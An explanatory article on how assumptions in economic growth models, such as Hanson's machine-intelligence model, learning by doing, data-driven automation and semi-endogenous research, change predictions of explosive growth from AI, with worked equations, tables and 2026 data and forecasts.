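# How Assumptions in Economic Growth Models Change Predictions of Explosive Growth from AI

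## Growth models and what explosive growth means

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces, usually measured as the yearly percentage change in inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP). A growth model is a small set of equations that relates this increase to its causes, such as more workers, more equipment or better technology. Economists built these models to explain why rich countries grow by about 2% a year. Some now use the same equations to ask how fast output would grow if machines could do most or all of the work that people do.

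Economic models give very different predictions of growth from AI. Output grows by 45% a year in a basic model by the economist Robin Hanson, and by about 2.5% in one by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, where tasks cannot replace one another. In other models, growth speeds up without limit. The models share most of their structure, and their predictions differ because of a few assumptions about technology, jobs and people.

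### Production functions

A production function is an equation that gives output from the amounts of labor, capital and technology that go into it. Capital here means buildings, machines and other equipment. The most common version is the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A × L^α × K^β

Y is output, L is hours of labor, K is capital and A is the level of technology. The exponents α (alpha) and β (beta) are the output shares of labor and capital. A 1% increase in labor raises output by α percent. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, doubling the number of workers with the same equipment raises output by 52%, and doubling the equipment with the same workers raises it by 32%. In models that separate computers from other capital, computers have their own exponent, γ (gamma).

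Economists call α labor's share because labor receives a fraction α of all income if each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, as in a perfectly competitive market. Wage statistics therefore give a rough estimate of α.

When the exponents add up to one, doubling both labor and capital doubles output. Economists call this constant returns to scale, and the usual argument for it is that a second, identical factory can be built next to the first. If the exponents add up to 1.1, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.14 (increasing returns). If they add up to 0.9, perhaps because both factories need scarce land, output is multiplied by 1.87. Technology isn't one of the inputs being doubled, because two factories can use the same blueprint. Under constant returns, an economy that doubles its labor and capital and also improves its technology therefore more than doubles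 its output.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Suppose machine time becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, and firms respond by using 2% more machine time per hour of labor. Then σ is 2. In the Cobb-Douglas form σ is always 1. A more general form leaves the choice to the modeler. For two equally important tasks, X₁ and X₂, it reads:

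Y = (½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose both tasks start at 1, so output is also 1. Machines then raise the first task to 100, while the second stays at 1.

| σ | Output when the first task reaches 100 | Limit if the first task grows forever |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | none |
| 2 | 30.3 | none |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |

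When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, the task that did not improve is a weak link because nothing can be produced without it. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold gain in the other task less than doubles total output. The improved task's share of income also falls from 50% to 1%, because its price falls faster than its use grows. At σ = 2, its share rises to 91%.

### Why people limit growth

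In ordinary models, growth stays slow because an economy can use its output to build more capital but not to create more people, at least not by investing in them as a firm invests in a factory.

In this example, the Cobb-Douglas economy above has α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and technology and the workforce stay fixed at 1. Each year the economy saves 20% of its output as new capital, and 5% of its existing capital wears out. The capital stock grows at first, but each extra machine adds less output than the one before because the same people must operate all of them, while wear rises in proportion to the stock. Growth stops when capital reaches about 10 and output about 2.5, because saving then only replaces what wears out. Doubling the saving rate to 40% raises output to 4, where growth stops again. In this textbook model, named after the economist Robert Solow, lasting growth has to come from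 more people or better technology.

A short calculation gives the rate. On a steady path, capital and output grow at the same rate g. With a constant workforce and constant returns, g equals the growth of technology plus β times g, which rearranges to:

g = (growth of technology) / α

Technology that improves by 1.2% a year yields growth of 2% when α is 0.6. Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output becomes capital, which raises output again. Each round is weaker than the last because the extra output does not increase labor.

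Labor was once part of the loop. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* retells a common account of earlier history, in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Falling birth rates then broke the link between output and population.

Machines that can do the work of people would restore it, and faster, because a factory can produce machines more quickly than a family can raise a worker. In the formula, α now covers only the work that still needs people. If α falls to 0.1, the same 1.2% of technical progress gives growth of 12% a year; at 0.03, growth is 40%. Growth rises in these examples because production depends less on people, while the rate of technical progress stays the same.

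At α = 0 the formula breaks down because there is no steady growth rate. Growth then equals the saving rate times the output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. If a unit of capital (machine workers included) yields 0.5 units of output a year, an economy with 20% saving and 5% depreciation grows by 5% a year. If better technology doubles that yield, the economy grows by 15%, and after another doubling by 35%. This assumes that nothing else runs short. Land, energy or raw materials could limit growth as labor does today.

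### Explosive growth, accelerating growth and singularities

Explosive growth means that world output grows by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years and is almost 14 times larger after a decade. At 2.5%, it takes 28 years to double.

The threshold is a convention, and nothing in the equations changes when an economy crosses it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published scenarios. In one, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% or more by the end of the decade. In another, the economy grows at a steady 18% a year, labor and capital are perfect substitutes, and wages have collapsed. That economy would double in just over four years and still not meet the definition. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use "explosive growth"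 more loosely, for rates well above recent trends, and put the odds of it by 2100 at roughly even if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor.

Accelerating growth means that the yearly growth rate keeps rising without leveling off, so output takes less and less time to double. A finite-time singularity is a stronger claim, that output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. This requires doubling times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings happen before that date.

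| Pattern | Years for doublings one to five | Years for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2.5% | 28, 28, 28, 28, 28 | infinite |
| Steady growth of 30% | 2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6 | infinite |
| Accelerating growth, no singularity | 28, 14, 9.3, 7, 5.6 | infinite |
| Finite-time singularity | 28, 14, 7, 3.5, 1.75 | 56 |

In the accelerating example, the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. Growth passes 30% a year after about 82 years and keeps rising, but output is always finite. In the singularity example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 56 years, so output in the model becomes infinite in year 56. No real economy can do that, which is a sign that the model stops applying earlier, when an input it leaves out becomes scarce.

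A singularity can also be far off. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the singularity would be 280 years away, and growth would stay below 30% for the first 255 years. Conversely, Hanson's 45% growth rate is explosive but constant, so it doesn't lead to a singularity.

Karger and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which AI automates research as well as production. Growth in these models can be double-exponential (the third row of the table) or hyperbolic (the last row).

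### Where technology comes from

In the models so far, technology is exogenous, meaning that the modeler picks a rate and technology improves at that rate whatever the economy does. At 1.2% a year, the level of technology doubles every 58 years, whether the economy employs a thousand researchers or a billion. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple, but it rules out any feedback from a larger economy to faster invention.

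Endogenous technology improves at a rate that depends on production, research or investment inside the model. Factories may learn from experience, so that the labor needed per unit falls by, say, 10% whenever total past production doubles. Or firms may pay for research because a better product lets them take a rival's customers. Peter Howitt and Philippe Aghion shared half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for a theory of growth based on this mechanism, known as creative destruction (Brown University, 2025).

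In semi-endogenous models, growth also comes from research, but new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research, r, measure this difficulty as the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With r = 0.5, doubling cumulative research improves technology by 41%, and doubling technology takes four times as much cumulative research. A research workforce of constant size adds a smaller percentage to the total each year, so progress slows. Steady growth therefore needs ever more research effort, and as long as only people can do research, their number also limits growth in these models.

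### Growth, pay and forecasts in 2026

US productivity is growing at its usual pace. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has risen by 2.2% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and the same as the average since 1947.

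Labor's share of income has moved more. In nonfarm businesses it fell to 53.0%, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6% in the same quarter. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report of Commerce Department data, adds that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 with this share below half.

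This decline may not mean that machines are taking over work and lowering α. AI is probably not the main cause, since labor's share peaked at about 58% around 1970 and its decline sped up in the 2000s. Common Dreams points to weaker unions, globalization and corporate consolidation. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports a record share for corporate profits, which could reflect market power as easily as automation. In the formula above, growth increases greatly only when α gets close to zero. Even if the whole drop from 58% to 50% were a fall in α, long-run growth would rise only from 2.1% to 2.4%, assuming technology improves by 1.2% a year.

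Forecasters expect little change in the growth rate. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth for the five years up to 2030 and up to 2050. They also forecast growth under a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

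| Median forecast of yearly US GDP growth | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14%. The scenario is close to the premise of the models with 18% or 45% growth, but the median economist expected only 3.5% growth under it, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 7%. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%. Most of the disagreement among experts was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less was about how soon it would arrive. The dispute is therefore largely about questions that growth models address, although the scenario describes what AI can do and allows for slow adoption. The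 sample is also limited, since only two of the 69 economists came from the group that the survey classed as well known.

Opinion may have shifted since. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, April 2026) quoted a New York Times report that economists were starting to take AI's threat to jobs seriously. A stronger claim, from a 2026 conference at Brown University in honor of Howitt, is that most economists who study the subject systematically now regard "exponential" growth as a feasible scenario. The source for this is weak, an unsigned text in Spanish from HeadTopics titled *Economistas revisan proyecciones de crecimiento por inteligencia artificial*. The speakers probably meant "explosive" growth, since even steady growth of 2% is exponential.

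The same text reports simulations that Jones presented there. US growth rises from 2.1% in 2020 to 3.2% in 2050 and 4.8% in 2075. Output per person in 2050 is about 15% above its old trend, which is consistent with roughly half a percentage point of extra growth a year over three decades. Bottlenecks, meaning tasks that machines cannot do or that people will not hand over, delay explosive growth until about 2150. People alive today would see it only if all the bottlenecks disappeared quickly.

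## Hanson's basic model, with technology that improves at a fixed rate

The basic model in Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, first drafted in 1998, adds computers to the Solow growth model and gives growth of 45% a year once machines can do all human work. Hanson wanted a conservative estimate, so he assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of what happens in the economy, and that doubling every input less than doubles output. Other versions in the paper let technology improve with experience, keep some jobs for people, or let people choose their hours.

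### The equations

The production function is the Cobb-Douglas form with computers as a separate input:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

A is general technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education and training. Computers get their own term because their prices have fallen much faster than other prices.

Labor comes from two sources:

L = H + U

H is human labor and U is labor by machines intelligent enough to replace people. The equation adds them, so a unit of machine labor does the same work as a unit of human labor. Adding ordinary computers (M) makes each worker more productive, which raises the demand for human labor, while U competes with it.

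The economy consumes part of its output (C) and invests the rest:

Y = C + new K + P × (new M + new U)

P is the cost of a computer, measured in ordinary goods. It is the same whether the computer is used as a tool or as a worker.

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by 71%. The human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1%. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7% a year.

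### When machines start to do human work

Investors decide when machine workers appear. If the interest rate is 5%, an ordinary machine that costs $1,000 has to earn $50 a year. A computer at the same price has to earn about $397, because it also loses value at a rate of $347 a year. An investor who expects less would do better to wait for the price to fall. In general:

Required yearly earnings of a computer = (I − g_P) × P

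Here, I is the interest rate and g_P is the growth rate of the computer price, which is negative. Investors buy ordinary computers until the last one adds only this much to output.

A machine worker's wages have to meet the same condition. Suppose that people earn $50,000 a year and a machine worker costs $4 million. The machine worker would have to earn about $1.6 million a year, so nobody builds one and U is zero. But the price halves every two years, while human wages in Hanson's model rise by 2.8% a year. After about nine years, a machine worker costs $163,000 and has to earn about $65,000 a year, which is what a person earns by then.

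Machine workers can become profitable even if their price never falls, because capital accumulation and better technology raise wages until they exceed the cost of a machine that can do the same work. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek credit Hanson with part of this argument. In the example above, a machine worker with a constant price of $4 million would have to earn only $200,000 a year, since it would not lose value. Without cheaper computers, wages would rise more slowly, by about 1.4% a year, and would take a century to reach that level. Falling prices therefore make machine workers profitable about 90 years sooner in this example.

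### Growth before and after the change

On a steady path, the return on ordinary capital stays constant, which means that K grows as fast as output, at the rate g. Computers have to earn less and less as they get cheaper, so people buy more of them and M grows faster, at g − g_P. Before machine workers exist, labor grows at the rate of the population, g_H. The production function then gives:

g = g_A + α g_H + β g + γ (g − g_P)

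Solving for g:

g = (g_A + α g_H − γ g_P) / (1 − β − γ)

With Hanson's numbers, the numerator is the sum of 1% for general technology, 0.375% for population and 0.693% for cheaper computers, which is 2.07%. Dividing by 0.48 gives growth of 4.3% a year, so output doubles every 16 years. Ordinary computers account for about 40% of technical progress.

Once investors build machine workers, labor also grows at g − g_P. The exponent α moves from the population term to the computer term:

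g = (g_A − (α + γ) g_P) / (1 − α − β − γ)

The numerator is now 1% plus 9.36% and the denominator is 0.23, so the instantaneous growth rate is 45%. At that rate, output grows 57% over a full year and doubles every 18 months.

| | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator (sources of growth) | 2.07% | 10.36% | 5.0 |
| Denominator | 0.48 | 0.23 | 2.1 (smaller) |
| Growth of output | 4.3% | 45% | 10.5 |

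The numerator grows because falling computer prices now affect inputs with a combined output share of 0.27, up from 0.02. Population growth drops out, but it contributed less than 0.4 points. The denominator shrinks because the economy can now build workers as well as equipment. The larger numerator alone would raise growth to 21.6%, and the smaller denominator alone to 9%. On a proportional scale, about two thirds of the increase comes from the numerator.

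Most of the effect therefore depends on computers getting cheaper. If their price stayed constant relative to other goods, machines that can do every human job would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%.

Hanson defends the 45% figure partly with an earlier projection based on world economic history. The median forecast, with large uncertainty, was that output would start to double every one to two years around 2025. Growth has not come close to that rate so far.

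### Falling wages and rising incomes

Human wages fall after the change because employers can use a machine instead. The wage can't stay above the cost of using a machine, (I − g_P) × P, which falls as fast as P if the interest rate is constant. Wages therefore halve every two years, and after a decade they are one thirty-second of what they were.

Output grows 90-fold over the same decade. The number of workers, nearly all of them machines, grows about 2,900-fold, so each worker produces much less. If each worker is paid what the last one adds to output, labor as a whole still receives a quarter of output, but people's share falls from 25% to about 0.01%. Hanson compares this with Malthus's theory of population, in which extra output brings extra workers until wages only cover the cost of supporting one more. If machines cost less to support than people, wages may fall below what a person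 needs to live.

Total human income can still rise because people may own the machines. Hanson's condition is that humans keep a constant fraction of all capital. They could own machine workers directly, or lend money to autonomous machines that repay the cost of their construction from their wages. Income from capital per person then grows by 43.5% a year (output growth minus population growth). For someone who starts with $50,000 in wages and $10,000 from capital:

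| Years after the change | Wages | Income from capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | $25,000 | $23,900 | $48,900 |
| 4 | $12,500 | $57,000 | $69,500 |
| 10 | $1,600 | $777,000 | $779,000 |

This person loses income at first but is far richer after ten years. They would have to reinvest much of the money to keep the same share of a fast-growing capital stock. Someone who starts without capital is left with $1,600. The model predicts average income for a given pattern of ownership, and nothing in it keeps ownership widespread.

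### Diminishing returns and land

Hanson assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together so that a steady growth rate exists. If α, β and γ added up to one, the denominator after the change would be zero, and growth would accelerate without limit. The gap between their actual sum, 0.77, and one works like the share of a hidden input that nobody can produce, such as land.

The results depend heavily on the size of this gap. Hanson also raises all three output shares by 20% and slows the growth of general technology to keep the economy's growth rate before the change the same. The shares then add up to 0.924, and output doubles in less than six months after the change.

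A gap of 0.23 is large compared with the actual share of natural resources in income, which Trammell and Korinek put below 5% and not noticeably rising. In their model with land, capital's share of output rises from 33% to 95% once machines can replace labor. The share of inputs that the economy cannot build therefore falls from 67% to 5%, which raises growth 13-fold according to the Solow formula for steady growth. An economy that grew by 2% would then grow by 27%, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth.

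Their calculation supports Hanson's tenfold rise in a different way, since the whole increase comes from the denominator and doesn't need machines to become cheaper than other goods. With both effects together, growth would be much faster. If Hanson's shares added up to 0.95 in the same proportions, again with growth of 4.3% before the change, output would later grow by 235% a year and double every three and a half months, so his assumptions are indeed conservative on this point.

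Whether land eventually stops growth depends more on how well other inputs can replace it than on its share of income today. In the Cobb-Douglas form, land slows growth but never stops it. With an elasticity of substitution below one, land would eventually become a bottleneck, its share of income would approach 100%, and growth would end. Trammell and Korinek think that such a limit is far away. Human energy use is less than 1/5,000 of the solar energy that reaches the earth, and rare-earth metals exist at low concentrations throughout the earth's crust. But a small resource share today doesn't rule out a limit after many more doublings, and at Hanson's rate output would double almost seven times in a decade.

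Land also affects wages. Trammell and Korinek compare human-like robots to immigrants who have the same skills as the existing population. Under constant returns, their arrival leaves wages unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If the amount of land is fixed, a growing number of workers and machines must share it. If people and machines are also perfect substitutes, wages stagnate when technology improves both equally and fall when it improves only machines. Wages in Hanson's model would also stagnate if computer prices stopped falling.

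Perfect substitution is important for this result. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a 5% land share and progress only in machines, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. At those elasticities, what people do still differs enough from what machines do that people benefit from having more machines.

### Interest rates and saving

Hanson assumes that the interest rate stays constant while output grows steadily. The rate can be constant before the change and again long after it, but it can't be the same in both periods. At 5% interest, Hanson's economy has ordinary capital worth ten years of output. To increase that stock by 45% a year, it would have to invest four and a half times its annual output. When computers are included, the economy can grow by 45% a year and still have output left to consume only if the interest rate is above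 about 33%.

Under a common assumption about savers, which Hanson says would keep the interest rate constant, that rate equals people's impatience plus the growth rate of consumption. If impatience is 2% a year, the interest rate rises from about 6% before the change to 47% after it, and investment rises from 36% of output to 74%. Growth stays below its eventual 45% while the interest rate is still rising. In Hanson's equations, this leaves output roughly a decade behind a path on which growth jumps to 45% at once.

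Lower saving would delay growth further but, as in the Solow model, would not change the final rate. If people saved only 30% of output, growth would still settle at 45%. Capital would then be so scarce that it returned about 130% a year.

Saving could matter more in models without land, where growth depends directly on how much people reinvest. In one that Trammell and Korinek describe, growth accelerates as technology improves, provided that people keep saving enough. The interest rate rises too, and people may react by saving less, because they expect to be rich later anyway. The standard equation for a saver's choice is:

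Growth of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) / η

η measures how strongly people prefer even consumption over time. With impatience of 2% and η of 2, consumption grows by 4% a year when interest is 10%, by 24% when it is 50%, and by 99% when it is 200%. Consumption can't keep growing this fast unless output does as well, so savers with these preferences always leave enough investment for growth to accelerate. The exception is if η itself rises quickly and without limit as people get richer. They would then become less and less willing to give up consumption today for more in the future, however high the return.

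Who saves may also matter. If wages fund part of the investment in automation, and automation lowers wages, automation could cut off its own funding. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when this stops being a problem. In their model, workers, owners of capital and owners of "artificial labour" each save a fixed fraction of their income. "Breakaway" occurs when saving by the owners of capital and artificial labour is enough to maintain the automated system and extend it to more tasks.

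More artificial labor always increases this saving, but it also costs more to maintain. Automating more tasks can help finance the process even if it lowers total output, because it moves income from workers to the owners of machines. The model therefore gives little reason to expect that falling wages alone would stop automation. It also allows for a long period in which machines do much of the work but still depend on workers' savings.

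In Hanson's model, people who own capital and machine workers receive 77% of output in the long run, if each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Investing 74% of output would use almost all of that income. The economy could invest this much without workers' savings, but only if these owners reinvested nearly all their income or the owners of land and other fixed inputs also saved a lot.

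Edhan and Hellman also find that more artificial labor reduces workers' total income if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines exceeds one divided by capital's share of output. This limit is 2.5 if capital's share is 0.4. Trammell and Korinek's limit of 20 follows the same rule, one divided by the output share of whatever stays fixed while machines multiply. Their limit is higher because they hold only land fixed, whereas Edhan and Hellman hold ordinary capital fixed in this calculation. Wages are therefore more likely to fall if machine workers arrive faster than the buildings and equipment they need.

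### Wear and the supply of machines

Hanson's model assumes that machines never wear out and can be built instantly. Adding wear changes the results little. If a sixth of all computers broke down each year, the $1,000 computer would have to earn $563 a year instead of $397, and machine workers in the earlier example would become profitable about a year later. The steady growth rate would remain 45%, because constant wear raises the required earnings without changing how fast they fall. A fixed construction time has a similar effect.

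A limit on how quickly factories can expand would have a larger effect. On Hanson's path, the number of machine workers multiplies by about 2.2 each year. If that number could grow at a rate of only 30% a year, that rate would replace population growth in the first formula, and output would grow by 19% a year. Machine workers would sell for more than they cost to make, and wages would fall by about 11% a year instead of 35%.

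Chip production has recently expanded at about the speed Hanson's model needs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But spending on information processing equipment is less than 2% of US output, according to Trammell and Korinek, while computers take up 26% of output on Hanson's path (with 47% interest). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, compared with more than three billion human workers worldwide. An agent is not equivalent to a worker, since it may work much faster but can't do physical jobs.

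### The price of computing

Hanson's assumption that computing prices halve every two years has held up well. Epoch AI calculates that the AI chips customers bought improved in performance per dollar by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. The price of a given amount of computing therefore halved every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. In an older Epoch AI dataset of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, the halving time was 2.46 years for all GPUs and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

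The price of AI itself has fallen much faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on benchmark tests falls five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. With these trends in place of Hanson's and everything else unchanged, the two formulas give:

| Price trend | Time for the price to halve | Growth before | Growth after |
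|---|---|---|---|
| Constant price | never | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| All GPUs, older data | 2.46 years | 4.0% | 37% |
| Hanson's assumption | 2 years | 4.3% | 45% |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 4.5% | 51% |
| Benchmark performance, fivefold a year | 5 months | 9.6% | 193% |

The last row shows why benchmark prices are hard to use in the model. If inputs with a 2% share of output became five times cheaper each year, the economy would already be growing by almost 10% a year. Since it isn't, either AI still has a much smaller share of output, or a fall in the price of a given benchmark score benefits the economy less than an equally large fall in the price of computing.

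Many chips became more expensive in 2026. Rental prices have risen since January by 160% for Nvidia's H200 chip, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100, according to data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Purchase prices rose too. One Nvidia workstation GPU went from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000 by August 2026 because of strong demand and a shortage of memory chips that may last through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also attributes higher rents to a run on GPUs as demand for AI models soared.

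These increases probably reflect demand growing faster than supply, since newer chips still do more computing for their cost. Hanson's model excludes shortages like this, in which factories can't expand fast enough, by assuming that investors get machines immediately and at cost. Prices have also moved unevenly before. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. If the slower rate had lasted, Hanson's formula would give growth of 11% after the change. The formula gives growth above 30% only if computer prices keep halving at least every 3.2 years.

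## Technology that improves with experience and research

In Hanson's basic model, technology improves at the same rate whether the economy is large or small. The same paper contains a short variation in which technology improves with experience. Technology then improves faster in a larger economy, better technology makes the economy larger still, and growth becomes far more sensitive to how much work machines do.

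### Learning by doing

Learning by doing is improvement that comes from producing things, without separate spending on research. In Hanson's version, general technology (A) depends on everything the economy has produced so far, and the price of a computer (P) depends on how much the economy has used computers so far:

A ∝ (total past output)^φ

P ∝ (total past computer use)^−ψ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Hanson sets φ (phi) at 0.23 and ψ (psi) at 0.89. With these values, doubling total past output raises A by 17%, and doubling total past computer use cuts the price of a computer by 46%.

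On a steady path, total past output grows at the same rate as output, g, so general technology improves at φ × g. Computer prices take one more step, because computer use grows at g plus the rate at which prices fall, as in the basic model. If p is that rate of decline:

p = ψ × (g + p), which rearranges to p = ψ/(1 − ψ) × g

Hanson's paper prints this step as p = ψ × g, which leaves out the effect of cheaper computers on computer use. The error doesn't affect the paper's results, because its final formula and numbers are based on the correct version. In the correct version, with ψ at 0.89, computer prices fall about eight times as fast as output grows. At 4.3% growth, they fall by 35% a year and halve every two years, as in the basic model. With the printed equation, they would halve every 18 years.

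Putting both rates into the growth formula of the basic model gives:

g = α g_H / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

The numerator is only population growth (g_H) times human labor's share of output. All the other drivers of growth that were previously set outside the model now depend on growth itself. With Hanson's shares, the numerator is 0.375% and the denominator is just under 0.09, so learning and investment together multiply population's contribution to growth by more than 11.

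If machines take over a few jobs, part of the human share α moves to the computer share γ, which the formula multiplies by 1/(1 − ψ), or about nine.

| Human share (α) | Computer share (γ) | Denominator | Steady growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.087 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 64% | 13 months |
| 0.24 | 0.03 | −0.003 | no steady rate | none |

These figures use unrounded values of φ and ψ. With the rounded values, the doubling time in the middle row is 15 months. When technology improves at a fixed rate, the same shift from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time only from 16 to 14 years.

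The result depends heavily on where the economy starts. Hanson's starting point is close to the threshold because experience has to account for all technical progress, with slow population growth as the only outside source of growth. If experience instead accounts for half of the progress in general technology and computer prices, and the other half continues at a fixed rate, growth still starts at 4.3% but accelerates without limit only once α falls below about 0.06. To reach that point, machines would have to take over 77% of human work by value, compared with 4% in Hanson's version.

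The steady rates in the table are also a poor guide to the first few decades. Just after the human share falls to 0.241, the economy grows by 5% a year, because it has not yet gained extra experience. If investment keeps pace with output, growth in Hanson's equations then takes about three centuries to reach 30%. At a share of 0.24, growth has no upper limit but still takes about two centuries to reach 30%. If machines took over all human work at once, growth would start at 45% and output would become infinite within a few years. How far an economy gets past the threshold therefore matters much more than whether it crosses it.

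### Data as a by-product of production

AI systems learn from data, and much of that data comes from people and machines doing their jobs. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) build this process into a growth model in *Data-Driven Automation*. Firms use either labor or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. Machines' productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is all the data the task has produced so far. The exponent η (eta) lies between zero and one, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. If data from every task were equally useful for all the others, this would be a version of learning by doing, with η in the role of φ.

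With a fixed number of machines, automation can start quickly but slows down later. When η is 0.2, as in one of the paper's simulations, halving the share of tasks done by people eventually takes about 15 times as long as the whole process up to that point. An economy that took ten years to reduce this share to 10% would need about 150 more to reach 5%.

Once the economy can invest in more machines, however, output becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive η, even if machines wear out quickly. When machines do nearly all tasks, doubling their number doubles output. The additional output yields more data, which makes every machine more productive, and data doesn't wear out. In Hanson's formula, this corresponds to an economy in which α is zero and the shares of capital and computers add up to one. The denominator is then −φ, which is negative for any amount of learning. If land had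 a 5% share of output, growth would accelerate only if η were above 0.05.

Wages first rise and then stagnate, because workers produce the data used to train the machines that replace them. The extent of automation depends on how easily tasks substitute for one another and how much data transfers between them. If data is useful only for the task that produced it and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 1/η (5 in the example), a fixed stock of machines can remain concentrated in a few data-rich tasks. With enough transfer of data between tasks, all tasks are automated in the long run. Full automation can take longer if data mostly improves a core of related tasks, such as software, because the core then draws machines away from other sectors.

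The assumption that data comes free with production fits self-driving cars better than law or medicine, where AI companies now pay professionals to produce training data. Farboodi and colleagues expect this problem to end once machines can do a task well enough to generate their own data. Their model also assumes all firms can use all data for free. If firms kept data to themselves, each would learn only from its own output, and the loop would be weaker. The singularity result gives no date, so acceleration could take years or centuries.

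### Research and the difficulty of new ideas

Research, unlike experience, has its own workforce, which a society can enlarge on purpose. The semi-endogenous model describes its effect on technology as follows:

Growth of A = c × S^λ / A^d

S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is below one, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The returns to research, r, equal λ/d.

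When research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of technology settles at r times that rate. With r = 1/3, research effort that grows by 6% a year eventually improves technology by 2% a year. If machines can do research, the number of people no longer limits research effort, which can then grow with the capital stock. Trammell and Korinek work out when this makes growth accelerate.

| What machines can do | Growth accelerates if |
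|---|---|
| Research, while production depends on people as much as now | r > 1 |
| Research, with capital having an output share of β in production | r > 1 − β |
| All research and all production | r > 0 |

If machines do only research, output grows in line with technology and the workforce, and so do capital and research effort. At r = 1/3, doubling technology doubles research effort, but maintaining the rate of progress would take eight times the research effort. Growth therefore doesn't keep accelerating, although its long-run rate rises from one third of the population growth rate to one half. Trammell and Korinek measure technology here by output per worker, whereas the estimate of 1/3 is based on output from given amounts of labor and capital. Converting the estimate to their measure would raise r to about 0.5, which is still too low for growth to keep accelerating.

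The economy could nevertheless grow quickly for a while. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers worldwide. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. Even at r = 1/3, a thousandfold increase in cumulative research would make technology ten times better, an improvement that would take 115 years at 2% annual growth. Faster research would also lead sooner to machines that can do production work.

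The condition in the second row of the table follows from a loop between capital and technology. With a constant workforce, output is proportional to A × K^β. If capital grows in line with output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1 − β)). Research effort grows with capital, which gives:

Growth of A ∝ A^(λ/(1 − β) − d)

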